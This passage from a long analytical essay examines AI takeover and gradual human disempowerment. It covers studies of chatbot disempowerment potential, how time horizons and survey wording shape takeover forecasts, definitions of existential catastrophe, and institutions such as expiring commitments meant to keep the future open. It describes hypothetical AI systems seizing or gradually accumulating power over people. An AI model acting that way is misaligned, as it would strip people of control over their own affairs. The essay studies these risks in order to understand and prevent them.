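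In 2026, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with the AI system Claude. They found severe potential for disempowerment, such as a risk of distorting someone's view of reality, in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. This potential became more common over time, and users tended to give higher ratings to conversations with more of it. The study measured potential in individual conversations, so it can't show whether users, let alone society, lost the ability to decide for themselves.

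States need people to pay taxes, carry out orders and fight, which gives citizens some leverage even in a dictatorship. A government that collected its revenue from AI companies and used machines as police would have less reason to listen to anyone else. Parliament could repeal any particular decision to use AI, at least at first. But *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) argues, without offering measurements, that each time officials bypass human judgment they weaken the institutions that exercise it. People might keep the right to vote but lack the expertise and standing to challenge what AI systems had decided.

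Countries that live off oil are a partial comparison, because their governments rely less on taxing citizens. In 2001, Michael Ross compared 113 countries and found that those with more oil wealth tended to be less democratic. A decade later, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found that becoming more dependent on oil or minerals did not generally make a country more authoritarian, so the link is disputed. The comparison is also limited because even an oil-rich dictator needs soldiers, while a ruler with capable robots might not.

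The whole change could be irreversible because people use each of these systems to repair the others. If AI drives down wages, a government can tax the companies that profit. If the government refuses, voters can replace it, provided they can still find out what is going on and organise. Two working systems can help correct a third that has stopped serving people, but if all three have stopped, none may be strong enough to correct the rest. Kulveit and colleagues expect such effects to reinforce each other, because economic power shapes culture and politics, while culture shapes what people buy and how they vote.

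Competition makes reversal harder still. An army that stops using AI may lose to one that doesn't, and a company that stops may go bankrupt. Like the southern railways, they might be able to change together even though none could safely change alone. But rival armies have much less reason to trust one another than railways that want to share passengers.

Sienicki and Sienicki point out that handing decisions to AI is not enough to disempower people permanently, since they may still be able to replace the systems or revise the arrangement. A case for permanent disempowerment must also show how people would lose every realistic means of restoring their influence. The evidence so far concerns the early steps in a loss of control, and no study of wages, chatbots or oil states has shown how people would lose those means.

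### Whether people would notice and act

Jedlička objects that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' contain too many feedback loops that make matters worse and none that counteract them. In these accounts, society slides towards disaster without serious opposition, which he thinks is unlikely given how people have responded to disruptive technology before. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. Many of the people whose jobs AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than those workers.

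He also doubts that disempowerment would be global. The European Union has a tradition of protecting workers, China's Communist Party tightly controls companies, and the United States regulates AI much less. If these differences last, people in one place might keep influence that people elsewhere had lost.

In the crossing model, resistance could delay or prevent an irreversible loss of control. Suppose that in year four people notice what is happening and begin to organise, so that their capacity to reverse it grows by 10 per cent a year instead of shrinking. Even if the effort needed for reversal keeps growing by 20 per cent a year, it doesn't exceed their capacity until about year 17. If they also stop that effort from growing, it never exceeds their capacity.

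But resistance can fail. The British government sent more than 12,000 troops against the machine-breakers and made machine-breaking punishable by death, and the textile industry went on mechanising. Jedlička accepts that the direct effects of these revolts were often short-lived and that today's protests are too small to halt the spread of AI. He also expects many people whose jobs depend on AI companies to form a bloc that defends those companies. People could therefore notice the problem, act on it in large numbers and still end up fighting each other.

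Kulveit and colleagues reply that people may notice the problem but be unable to respond effectively, because they would have to work through institutions that no longer serve them. Revolution might not be an option either if AI gave the state a much stronger security apparatus. In a later post, *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, Kulveit complains that doubters tend to move the hard part of the problem around, relying on the state to fix the economy and then on voters to fix the state, without explaining what will keep the voters informed and powerful.

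This complaint is fair against any proposal that assumes one of the systems will keep working, but it is less persuasive as a general reply because people have often repaired several institutions at once. South Koreans ended military rule through mass protests in the late 1980s, and built independent unions and freer newspapers at about the same time. But their rulers still needed them as workers and soldiers, so the example doesn't show what would happen if rulers no longer needed their people.

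It may also be hard to notice the loss in time. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that human control over military AI could shrink so subtly that no one detects it before people have ceded their authority. Researchers still lack a formal definition of gradual disempowerment, which they need to work out what to measure. They also need a way to distinguish AI that helps people make decisions from AI that displaces them.

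*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* estimates that catastrophes from gradual disempowerment are about a tenth as likely as ones caused by misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power. People could respond to gradual problems as they emerge, whereas a coup or an AI takeover may become obvious only when it is too late to stop. It also questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. People can be selfish and incompetent, and AI systems that shared their goals might give them more effective control over what happens.

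Slow change gives people more opportunities to respond than a coup does, but they may not use them, because in the crossing model the last chance to start reversing the change comes while reversal still looks feasible. The benefits of handing decisions to AI systems depend on whose goals those systems share. An AI system that faithfully serves one company will help that company compete, and that competition may be what prevents companies from slowing down together.

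Others doubt gradual disempowerment because they expect AI to be more dangerous in some other way. One reader of Kulveit's post expects faster progress and more concentrated power, and thinks society is unlikely to keep its present structure long enough to erode gradually. If this reader is right, gradual disempowerment is less likely, but only because something more sudden would probably happen first.

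### Domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement

The philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes three ways AI could disempower people. As Chin and colleagues summarise them, AI systems dominate people by actively exercising power over them, incapacitate people by undermining their power to get what they want, and disenfranchise people by playing the key role in determining humanity's future. Bales discusses these as forms of AI takeover, but none strictly requires AI to seize power, and they differ in what has to last for the disempowerment to continue.

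| Form | Does it need a seizure? | Does it have to be permanent? |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | No, people could hand over power gradually, but an AI system must hold it | No |
| Incapacitation | No, and no AI system has to hold power | No |
| Disenfranchisement | No, people could let AI systems decide | The AI systems' role can be brief if its effects last |

A ruler can dominate people even if they can remove it next year. For example, if an AI system ran a country's police and courts for a month before people removed it, it would have dominated the country's people for that month.

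People could be incapacitated without anyone ruling over them. Suppose that AI systems used by thousands of banks interact badly and stop all electronic payments for three weeks. People can't buy food, but nobody has gained power over them. The same might be true if most people lost the ability to earn a living over a much longer period. Kulveit and colleagues call it absolute disempowerment when people can no longer meet their basic needs, and relative disempowerment when their share of influence shrinks, even though they may be getting richer.

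Disenfranchisement concerns the future by definition, so it has the closest connection with permanence. But only the effects of AI systems' decisions have to last. Imagine that governments ask AI systems to write the rules for settling other planets, adopt the rules within a week and then switch the systems off. If the settlers can never change those rules, AI systems will have played the key role in determining much of humanity's future, even though they seized nothing and held no power afterwards. Whether the governments lost control would depend on whether they understood the rules well enough to have rejected them.

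## How the time horizon changes what counts as a takeover

Two hypothetical histories both begin today. In the first, a group of people or AI systems seizes control of every government within a week and rules for 30 years, until a revolt removes it. Its schools and borders still affect people's lives for several generations, but 200 years from now, nothing that anyone cares about depends on whether the group ever ruled.

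In the other history, people hand over the world's important decisions to a network of AI systems at a steady pace, without anyone seizing control, and after 300 years the network makes all of them. By then people can no longer take those decisions back, and the network is still in charge in year 1,000.

The verdicts on the thirty-year regime and the slow handover depend on the date and on what one wants to know.

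| Question | History | Year 1 | Year 50 | Year 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does anyone hold supreme power now? | Thirty-year regime | Yes | No | No |
| | Slow handover | No | No | Yes |
| Has there been a takeover? | Thirty-year regime | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| | Slow handover | No | No | Yes |
| Does the transfer of power still make a difference? | Thirty-year regime | Yes | Yes | No |
| | Slow handover | Hardly | Somewhat | Yes |

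In year 50, nobody holds supreme power in either history, so asking only who rules the world would not distinguish them. Yet one world is recovering from a dictatorship, and in the other, AI systems make a sixth of the important decisions.

A takeover that is later reversed is still a takeover. Napoleon conquered much of Europe, although he had lost it all by 1815. The thirty-year regime was likewise a takeover, but whether it controlled the long-run future depends on whether it could have made its power or its effects last. Under the seven-day rule for coups, the regime would have qualified in its second week, but the slow handover never could, because it has no seizure from which to count the days.

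It is also hard to say when the handover happened. The network makes half the decisions by year 150, but people might be unable to reverse the process from year 100 on, because by then they no longer know how to run farms and power stations without the network. Someone living in year 101 would see that people still made two-thirds of the decisions and might reasonably deny that anything decisive had happened.

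### Deadlines and durations

A time horizon can be a deadline by which a takeover must happen or a minimum time it must last. An event is more likely to count as a takeover if the deadline is later or the minimum time is shorter.

Suppose that in any year when nobody has supreme power, there is a 0.2 per cent chance that someone takes over, and that whoever takes over then has a 1 per cent chance of losing power each year. These figures are invented, and the constant rates are a simplification.

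| Horizon | Chance of at least one takeover by then | Chance that someone who took over is in power then | Chance that a takeover today would last until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.2% | 0.2% | 99% |
| 50 years | 10% | 8% | 61% |
| 100 years | 18% | 12% | 37% |
| 1,000 years | 86% | 17% | Less than 1 in 20,000 |

Over 1,000 years, a takeover is very likely at some point, but probably nobody will hold supreme power at the end, and today's ruler almost certainly won't. Two forecasters who agree on all of this could therefore put the chance of a takeover at 86 per cent and 17 per cent, if the first counts a takeover at any point and the second counts only supreme power held at the end.

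Whether a seizure of power counts as a takeover also depends on how likely the power must be to last. Suppose it has a 1 per cent chance of ending each year. If it only has to be more likely than not to last, it qualifies over time horizons of up to about 69 years, which includes 50 years but not 100. If it has to be 90 per cent likely to last, it qualifies only over horizons of up to about ten and a half years.

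If the yearly hazard is constant, doubling the time horizon squares the probability that control lasts. Requiring a 61 per cent chance over 50 years is therefore equivalent to requiring about a 37 per cent chance over 100. Requiring even odds over 1,000 years would mean a yearly hazard below 0.07 per cent, about a thirtieth of the rate at which monarchies failed in Geddes and colleagues' data.

### How wording moves forecasts

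Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues. It asks them how likely advances in AI are to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The phrase "similarly permanent" means that the disempowerment must last as long as extinction would. The basic question doesn't set a date by which either outcome must happen.

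*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al.) describes a 2023 survey with 2,778 respondents. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, each respondent received, at random, one of three wordings of a question about the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. About a quarter of respondents estimated the chance of this happening within 100 years. Another wording specified people's inability to control future AI systems as the cause.

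| Wording in 2023 | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Advances in AI cause the outcome, with no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
| Advances in AI cause the outcome within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| People's inability to control AI causes the outcome, with no deadline | 10% | 19.4% |

Respondents did not choose their wording, so these differences come from the wording or from chance, not from differences in belief between the groups. Taken literally, the means imply that almost nine-tenths of the risk falls in the first 100 years, with less than 2 percentage points left for all later centuries combined. Researchers may believe this, because AI that is going to cause a catastrophe might do so soon after people build it. But many may have paid little attention to the deadline.

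When the question mentioned losing control of AI, the median answer was twice as high. It should have been no higher, because an inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI could cause the outcome. Perhaps the mention of control made the catastrophe easier to imagine. If a few extra words can change the answers that much, a small difference between the answers with and without a deadline is weak evidence about what researchers expect to happen after the first century.

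AI Impacts draws the safer conclusion that someone who sees a 5 per cent chance of disempowerment within 100 years must see at least a 5 per cent chance of it over all time. This holds because the 100 years are a deadline for disempowerment to happen. A 5 per cent chance of disempowerment that lasts 100 years would not imply a 5 per cent chance of disempowerment that lasts forever.

Summaries often leave out part of the survey question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the 14.4 per cent figure as the mean "extinction risk within 100 years", although a respondent who expected everyone to survive in permanent, comfortable powerlessness could also have given a high answer.

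The latest results come from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, a survey that AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, the median answer to the question without a deadline was 10 per cent and the mean was 18.3 per cent. Across all three wordings, with 1,489 answers, the mean was 18.2 per cent. The deadline could still have had an effect that doesn't show in the pooled mean, since in 2023 the 100-year wording lowered the mean while the wording about control raised it.

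The median doubled from 5 to 10 per cent on the same question, so either researchers became more worried or a different mix of them replied. But the change is smaller than it looks, because the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, and in 2023 between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents, depending on the wording, had already given at least 10 per cent. A fairly small shift was therefore enough to move the median from 5 to 10.

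Wording had a much larger effect on dates. In the 2024 survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. For the full automation of every occupation, the year was 2098. Portfolio reports that the people who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. The gap also affects how one reads a 100-year deadline. If someone expects AI to become dangerous only once it can do every job, and expects that in 2098, the deadline leaves about 25 years after that date in which the catastrophe could count.

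When a survey's wording, sample and date all change together, researchers cannot tell which change affected the answer. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts question, and the median before the event was in the 40 to 60 per cent range. But these respondents had chosen to attend, and they picked from ranges instead of writing a number. The question also had a new parenthesis about AI development continuing "unimpeded", and AI had advanced for more than two years since the 2023 survey.

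*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, came closer to isolating differences in belief. In April and May 2023, 22 people who disagreed about the danger discussed it with each other. The concerned group, all experts in relevant fields, put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The sceptical group, mainly superforecasters with excellent records of predicting world events, put it at 0.12 per cent. Both groups answered the same question, so wording cannot explain why the concerned group's estimate was more than 150 times higher.

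80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that even some of the sceptics saw a real chance of a catastrophe over the next 1,000 years. If the yearly risk after 2100 stayed at the level each group expected before then, it would add up over 1,000 years to only about 1.5 per cent for the sceptics, compared with 94 per cent for the concerned group. So those sceptics must have expected most of the danger to come after 2100, unless they had a milder kind of catastrophe in mind. The dispute about whether AI will cause a catastrophe was therefore partly about timing.

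In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent. By takeover he meant that AI systems would govern the world without sharing people's values or caring much about helping them. He gave a 46 per cent chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. The higher figure includes the 22 per cent chance of takeover, a 9 per cent chance that most people would die for other reasons, such as a more destructive war, and a 15 per cent chance of some other irreversible mistake, such as a permanent dystopia or an unwise commitment.

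Christiano gave both estimates at the same time, so the gap between 22 and 46 per cent is entirely due to the difference in the question. He warned that his numbers were rough and that he might say 33 per cent one day and 66 per cent the next. He also thought that if nobody tried to prevent a takeover, the chance of one by AI systems that people had built would be about 50 per cent. If nobody ever tried, and nothing else went wrong, he put the chance of an eventual takeover at 80 to 90 per cent.

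Christiano's ten years begin when powerful AI arrives, whereas the forecasting institute's deadline is a fixed date. If powerful AI arrived in 2095, a catastrophe in 2103 would count for Christiano but not for the institute. A forecaster might therefore give a low probability for a fixed date because they expect powerful AI to arrive late or because they think a catastrophe is unlikely once it arrives.

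Christiano's 2023 odds are out of date. In September 2026, he saw a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). Two months later, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), he saw a reasonable chance that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. He is on OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself. Mother Jones describes the idea that a government could be overthrown by May as an outlier even among people who fear AI takeover, most of whom expect such risks to be a few years away. Christiano has clearly become more worried about the near future, but his November warning is also about a different kind of event, because it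 would include a government losing power for a week and then regaining it.

The two histories at the start of this section show how much these questions leave out. Suppose powerful AI arrives this year and AI systems lead the thirty-year regime.

| Question | Does the thirty-year regime count? | Does the slow handover count? |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, no deadline | No, because people recover | Yes |
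| AI Impacts, within 100 years | No | Only if people can no longer reverse it by year 100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, by 2100 | No | Only if people can no longer reverse it by 2100 |
| Christiano's AI takeover | Yes | Yes, unless the AI systems share people's values |
| Christiano's irreversible damage within ten years | No | Almost certainly not, as it is 3 per cent complete |

The thirty-year regime could kill a billion people and still count as a takeover under only one of the five questions, so low answers to the other four don't show that such a regime is unlikely.

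### "Permanent" in definitions of existential catastrophe

Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* recounts that he defined it as a risk that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A 2012 version refers to "premature extinction" and the destruction of that potential, but keeps the word "permanent".

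In *The Precipice*, Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, by which he means all the futures still open to us. This implies permanence, since a civilisation that will recover still has its potential. Besides extinction, his main examples are a collapse and a dystopia from which humanity cannot recover, but he also counts a collapse that leaves a remote chance of recovery, because nearly all of the potential has gone. *Venn diagrams of existential, global, and suffering catastrophes* points out that a dystopia might arrive with little or no bloodshed, so the slow handover could count as an existential catastrophe even if nobody died.

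*Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* argues that a separate category of "unrecoverable" or "permanent" states is unnecessary. The objection has some merit, because anyone who already knew how likely recovery was, and how good the recovered world would be, would learn nothing more from hearing the state called unrecoverable. The label is still useful as shorthand if people say how small a chance of recovery they mean.

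In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) compares definitions based on what actually happened with definitions based on what could be expected at the time of the event. Under the first kind, an existential catastrophe is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Under the second, it is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the *expected* value, which is the average value of possible futures weighted by their probabilities. Greaves suggests that "a large fraction" might mean 90 per cent, though 50 per cent would also be reasonable.

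Suppose the future is worth 100 units if people stay free and nothing if a dictatorship rules forever. A group takes over, and on the evidence it has a 60 per cent chance of ruling forever and a 40 per cent chance of falling fairly soon. Expected value drops from 100 to about 40. Looking ahead, this 60 per cent loss is an existential catastrophe by the 50 per cent standard but not by the 90 per cent one. If the group falls after thirty years, then looking back, the takeover was not an existential catastrophe by either standard, because thirty years is 0.003 per cent of a million-year future.

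Greaves thinks the backward-looking definition is reasonable but worries that it may count too many acts as existential catastrophes. Even trivial acts affect which people are born later. If someone helps a stranger across the road, and this unpredictably leads to a permanent dictatorship a century later, the definition counts the help as an existential catastrophe. She finds this a little strange, though perhaps harmless, since nobody could have known and refusing to help might have been just as disastrous.

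Forward-looking definitions have trouble with slow change. If the slow handover reduces the expected value of the future by about one unit a year for a century, no single year contains a catastrophe. One of Greaves's candidate definitions avoids this problem by comparing two dates. An existential catastrophe occurs between them if expected value is lower at the later date by a large enough fraction. The handover is then a catastrophe between year 0 and year 100 but not between year 40 and year 41.

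Greaves says that her preferred approach and Ord's are equivalent in theory once one understands "potential" in the best way. On either approach, a takeover need not be a catastrophe. If the AI systems that replaced people were sentient and intelligent and lived well, or made sure that others lived well, the future might keep most of its value even though people had lost control of it.

### Judging permanence before the end

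Greaves points out that, on the backward-looking definition, nobody can be certain in advance that an event is an existential catastrophe. A dictatorship backed by AI might look permanent and then fall. People can still act on the risk, because an action that makes a probably permanent takeover less likely reduces existential risk even if nobody could confirm that the takeover would have lasted.

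People can also mistake a permanent takeover for a reversible one. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that AI has made impossible to overthrow, although only its inner circle knows this. Everyone else organises a resistance and may reasonably hope, for the rest of history, that freedom is close. She thinks the catastrophe happened when the dictatorship took over, so discovering later that it was permanent would not be a new catastrophe.

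This is hard to build into a definition that depends on evidence. Suppose the public thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the dictatorship is permanent, so the future has an expected value of 90. If people then found proof of permanence, their estimate would fall to zero, and the discovery would seem to destroy 90 units of value. To avoid this, Greaves considers what the discovery would *cause*. Finding the proof would not make the dictatorship any more secure, so in this calculation the chance of permanence stays at 10 per cent and the discovery destroys no value. Another solution is to use objective chances instead of evidence. On that view, the chance of recovery fell to almost zero on the day of the takeover, whether or not anyone knew.

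Waiting to see whether a regime lasts does not help much. A regime with a constant 0.07 per cent chance of ending each year has even odds of lasting another 1,000 years. An observer would have to watch it survive for about 4,300 years to be 95 per cent confident, from its record alone, that its annual risk was no higher than that. For any horizon, the same test requires a record more than four times as long as the period being predicted.

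Any useful judgement about whether a regime will last must rest on how it works. One can find out whether it depends on people who might refuse to obey, what would happen if its machines broke down, and whether anyone outside its reach could attack it. This evidence is better at showing that power is temporary than that it is permanent, because a single workable plan for removing the ruler is enough to show that it is temporary, and nobody can rule out every possible plan. Courts and arbitrators have accepted much less than proof of permanence, as Taft did when he recognised Tinoco's short-lived regime in Costa Rica as a government.

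### Whether everyone loses control eventually

Over a long enough horizon, it may seem that nobody keeps control, because usable energy will eventually run out and no ruler can outlast it. If a takeover had to last forever, there could never be one. And if people are going to lose control anyway, an AI takeover only makes them lose it sooner.

Greaves addresses the same problem for extinction. Humanity will certainly die out eventually, so extinction is a catastrophe only when it comes too early. The same reply works for control. If people could have directed their future for a million years but lose that ability after 100, they have lost 99.99 per cent of that time, even though the usurper will also lose power when the stars burn out.

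Calling a loss of control "too early", however, requires an estimate of how long control would otherwise have lasted, which is harder to make than the equivalent estimate for extinction. Physics sets an outer limit on survival, but it doesn't show how long people would have stayed in charge of their own affairs if a particular takeover had failed. If the chance of a takeover were a constant 0.2 per cent each year, people would stay in control for 500 years on average before the next one. Preventing a takeover today would then add about 500 years of control, which is a long time but far less than a million years.

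Control would last much longer if preventing one takeover also made later ones less likely. Suppose the yearly risk starts at 0.2 per cent and halves every century. The total risk then levels off, leaving about a two in three chance of keeping control until the physical limit. A group that faces the same risk every year will eventually lose control, but early loss isn't inevitable for every group.

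Unless medicine changes a great deal, everyone alive today will be dead in about 120 years, and so will have lost control by then whatever happens with AI. Nobody calls this a takeover, because they will have left the world to successors whom they raised and taught. Over 1,000 years, the group that keeps or loses control has to include those successors. People who disagree about whether AI systems could be among them will also disagree about whether a slow handover to AI took control away from the group.

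## Lasting power that keeps the future open

Someone who fears every kind of permanent rule might want a caretaker, an authority whose only job is to prevent such rule. The caretaker would last indefinitely and stop anyone, including itself, from permanently settling the long-run future. It would stop a religious movement from programming the world's AI systems to enforce its creed forever, and it would break up a company's claim to so many star systems that nobody could ever catch up. Otherwise, it would leave people to govern themselves and change their minds.

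Philosophers have described worlds that would need something similar. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, MacAskill (2026) mentions Robert Nozick's "meta-utopia", in which many communities pursue different visions of the good society, people can leave whenever they wish, and no community can impose its vision on the others. For such a world to last a million years, something has to keep stopping any community that tries to impose its vision.

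### A referee or a ruler

A competition regulator can block every merger in the shoe industry without deciding which shoes people wear. The caretaker seems to have similar power over the year 3000, because it controls only the conditions under which others choose. What people believe then will depend on what they and their ancestors wanted, so by Dowding's test the caretaker has no power over the world's religion.

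But keeping the future open also rules out some futures. If everyone alive agreed on a way of life and wanted to bind their descendants to it, the caretaker would refuse. The caretaker would also need a great deal of judgement, because nearly every large decision closes off some options. If it let a colony ship of ten thousand people leave for a star but stopped another of ten million, based on how many people each carried, it would have helped to choose who settles that star.

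Whether the caretaker controls the long-run future depends mostly on whether it can drop its rule. If it can do so whenever it likes, it has all the powers of the permanent ruler but chooses not to use most of them. By Chin and colleagues' definition, it then controls the long-run future generally, since control doesn't require using the ability. If it can't drop the rule, it controls much less. Its designers settled one feature of the future, that the rest stays open, and the caretaker carries out their decision, with discretion only in hard cases.

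A caretaker that can't drop its rule also breaks it, strictly speaking, because permanent openness is itself a permanent feature. The rule therefore needs an exception for itself. A reader of Forethought's newsletter would welcome something like permanent openness and suggests that society should perhaps never give more than a provisional answer to how to live, "even eons onwards". People could still act on provisional answers, and would lose only what requires a final commitment, such as a treaty that neither side could ever break.

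### What an open option is worth

One economic argument for keeping options open came from research on the destruction of wild places. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Henry (1974), in *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*, analysed irreversible choices whose value will become clearer with time. For example, a government could flood a valley for a reservoir now or decide in ten years. If it waits and learns that few people care about the valley, it can still build the dam, but if it builds now and learns that many people cared, it can't get the valley back. Waiting therefore has an extra value, which economists call quasi-option value, even if the government isn't averse to risk. According to *Exploring cost-benefit analysis of research, development and innovation infrastructures* (2016), Arrow and Fisher accepted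 that the idea applies well beyond the environment.

Suppose a world government has to pick one of two constitutions, A and B, and nobody will ever be able to replace the one it picks. One is worth 100 and the other nothing, and A has a 60 per cent chance of being the good one. Picking A now is worth 60 on average. If the government waits, it will learn which constitution is good and pick that one, but the delay reduces the value by 10, so waiting is worth 90.

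The danger is that someone else seizes power during the wait and leaves nothing of value. If the chance of this is *q*, waiting is worth

90 × (1 − *q*),

which is more than 60 as long as *q* is below one third. The tolerable risk per year depends on how long the learning takes. It is about 4 per cent a year for a ten-year wait, 0.4 per cent for a century and 0.004 per cent for 10,000 years.

This calculation assumes that choosing a constitution ends the danger. If a usurper could overturn constitution A as easily as he could interrupt the debate about it, the risk reduces both values in the same proportion, and waiting is always better. So fear of a seizure justifies haste only if the hasty choice would help to prevent one. The threshold also rises if a seizure would not destroy all value. If the usurper would leave a world worth 30, waiting is better until the risk reaches one half.

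The government could also adopt A now in a form that people can replace. If replacing it would reduce the outcome's value by 20, this option is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92, slightly more than waiting. However, a constitution that people can replace may do little to keep a usurper out.

Economists disagree about how general the preference for flexibility is. The original results covered all-or-nothing choices and linear benefits. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (2009) finds that only a restricted class of preferences makes people more cautious regardless of what they expect to learn. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* argues that the preference for flexibility holds more widely than economists usually recognise, but that it fails for people who are very unwilling to trade consumption now for consumption later.

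Waiting can also close options. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, so a government that puts off cutting emissions until it knows more about the climate is making an irreversible choice. According to *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026), waiting can be best when people learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is better when learning is slow and a tipping point may be close. A world that puts off any protection against seizures until it finds the ideal one faces the same trade-off.

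### Easy to change and easy to overturn

MacAskill's essay *Viatopia* (Forethought, 2026) introduces the term "viatopia" for a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He suggests that such a society should keep a wide variety of futures possible, but he also wants its own structures to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. These aims conflict, because any procedure for repealing bad rules could also help a usurper repeal good ones.

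The conflict grows with time, as an invented example shows. Five independent bodies vote on changes to a world constitution. Each has a 90 per cent chance of approving a change that society needs and a 10 per cent chance of approving a hostile one that would give somebody permanent power.

| Approvals required | A needed change passes | A hostile change passes | At least one of 100 hostile changes passes |
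|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 0.9% | 58% |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 0.05% | 4.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 0.001% | 0.1% |

If someone attempts a hostile change every ten years, a majority rule will probably let one through within a thousand years, although it looks safe in any single vote. Unanimity almost removes this danger but blocks two in five needed changes. That may be acceptable, because reformers can try again, with a 93 per cent chance of at least one success in three independent attempts, while a successful usurper would prevent a second vote.

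The weak point is the assumption that the five bodies decide independently. If all five took advice from the same AI system, whoever controlled that advice might win all five votes at once.

### Commitments with an expiry date

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) proposes that any major new law or institution should lapse after a set period unless people reauthorise it. He thinks this matters most for questions that nobody is yet wise enough to settle, such as what rights AI systems should have and how people should use resources in space. The period could last 20 years or until a certain amount of computation has been done, so a society with very fast AI systems would have to reconsider sooner.

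MacAskill takes the idea partly from Thomas Jefferson, who wrote to James Madison in 1789 that "the earth belongs always to the living generation" and that every law should expire after 19 years. Jefferson had calculated from mortality tables that most adults alive at any time would be dead 19 years later. MacAskill points out that the argument would fail for an immortal generation, but he suspects that over long periods we should treat a person's later self as somebody else.

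The American constitution protected the import of slaves until 1808. Before then, Congress could not ban it and nobody could amend the clause. President Jefferson signed a ban that took effect on 1 January 1808, the first day the constitution allowed. The expiry date led to a ban because the clause's opponents had enough votes in Congress, and no one had to leave office for the protection to lapse.

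MacAskill's example is Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites. Governments founded it in 1964 under interim agreements, and the permanent ones took effect in 1973. He says the temporary terms helped bring in countries other than the United States. The American member, Comsat, began with about 61 per cent of the votes, and the permanent agreements capped any member's share at 40 per cent. But Comsat needed the other members, since an international call requires a ground station at both ends. A country whose AI systems could do everything for it would have less reason to make such a concession.

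An expiry date also needs someone to enforce it, as Hitler's Enabling Act showed when its own expiry date failed. From 1689, the English Parliament let the army punish deserters in peacetime only under an act that Parliament had to keep renewing. A king who ignored the expiry date could not lawfully have punished soldiers who deserted. The risk of desertion gave the date some force, but it would not constrain a ruler with robot soldiers that never desert.

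Engineers could instead build the date into the robots, so that the robots stop obeying the ruler when that date passes. This works only if the ruler cannot change the date. If some other group can change it, that group holds the real power, and if nobody can, society has made a permanent commitment. A reliable limit on temporary power may therefore need at least one permanent rule.

Renewal can also become a formality. Britain's income tax still expires every April, but Parliament has kept it going since 1842. MacAskill worries instead that rival groups might spend huge resources competing for influence whenever a renewal came up. The group that would gain most from a lapse would have an advantage, because it would only have to block an agreement.

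### Whether a temporary authority would leave

For about three centuries, Roman dictators took office in emergencies for up to six months and then gave up their powers. Sulla took the post without a time limit in 82 BC, though he later resigned. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. The six-month limit had worked while dictators depended on other magistrates and on an army of citizens who expected to go home.

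A project that built superintelligent AI might not depend on anyone else. MacAskill accepts that the project might hand power back to political leaders or release its models to everyone, but notes that this would be its own decision.

Its leaders might also refuse for moral reasons. MacAskill observes that declining to lock in one's values can seem reckless, because a fascist regime might later take over. The option-value argument gives people who are sure they are right little reason to wait. In the example of the two constitutions, a government that was 95 per cent confident in A would value picking it now at 95 and waiting at 90, so it would see no reason to wait even if there were no risk of a seizure.

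In *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests starting with very short commitments. The country that leads in AI might pause development for one month, then decide whether it needs another. A global convention might spend a month writing a constitution that lasts only a year. Each extension would let people decide whether they need more time, with better AI advice.

These are the same steps that lead to lock-in escape velocity, and one reader replied that a series of ever longer constitutions could gradually lead to lock-in. But the reader also pointed out that a ruler who extends his power already wants to keep it, whereas a convention's members may change their aims as they deliberate, so it is less clear that one extension would lead to the next. Another reader warned that opponents of pauses would see a one-month pause as the start of an indefinite one, making even the month harder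 to get.

### The long reflection

Ord and MacAskill have promoted a "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what kind of future would be best before committing to one. In *How long is the long reflection?* (2026), Stefan Torges of Forethought traces how its proposed length has changed. In 2018, MacAskill imagined 10 billion people debating for 10,000 years, or perhaps a million. By 2026, he thought superintelligent AI might make the process quite short.

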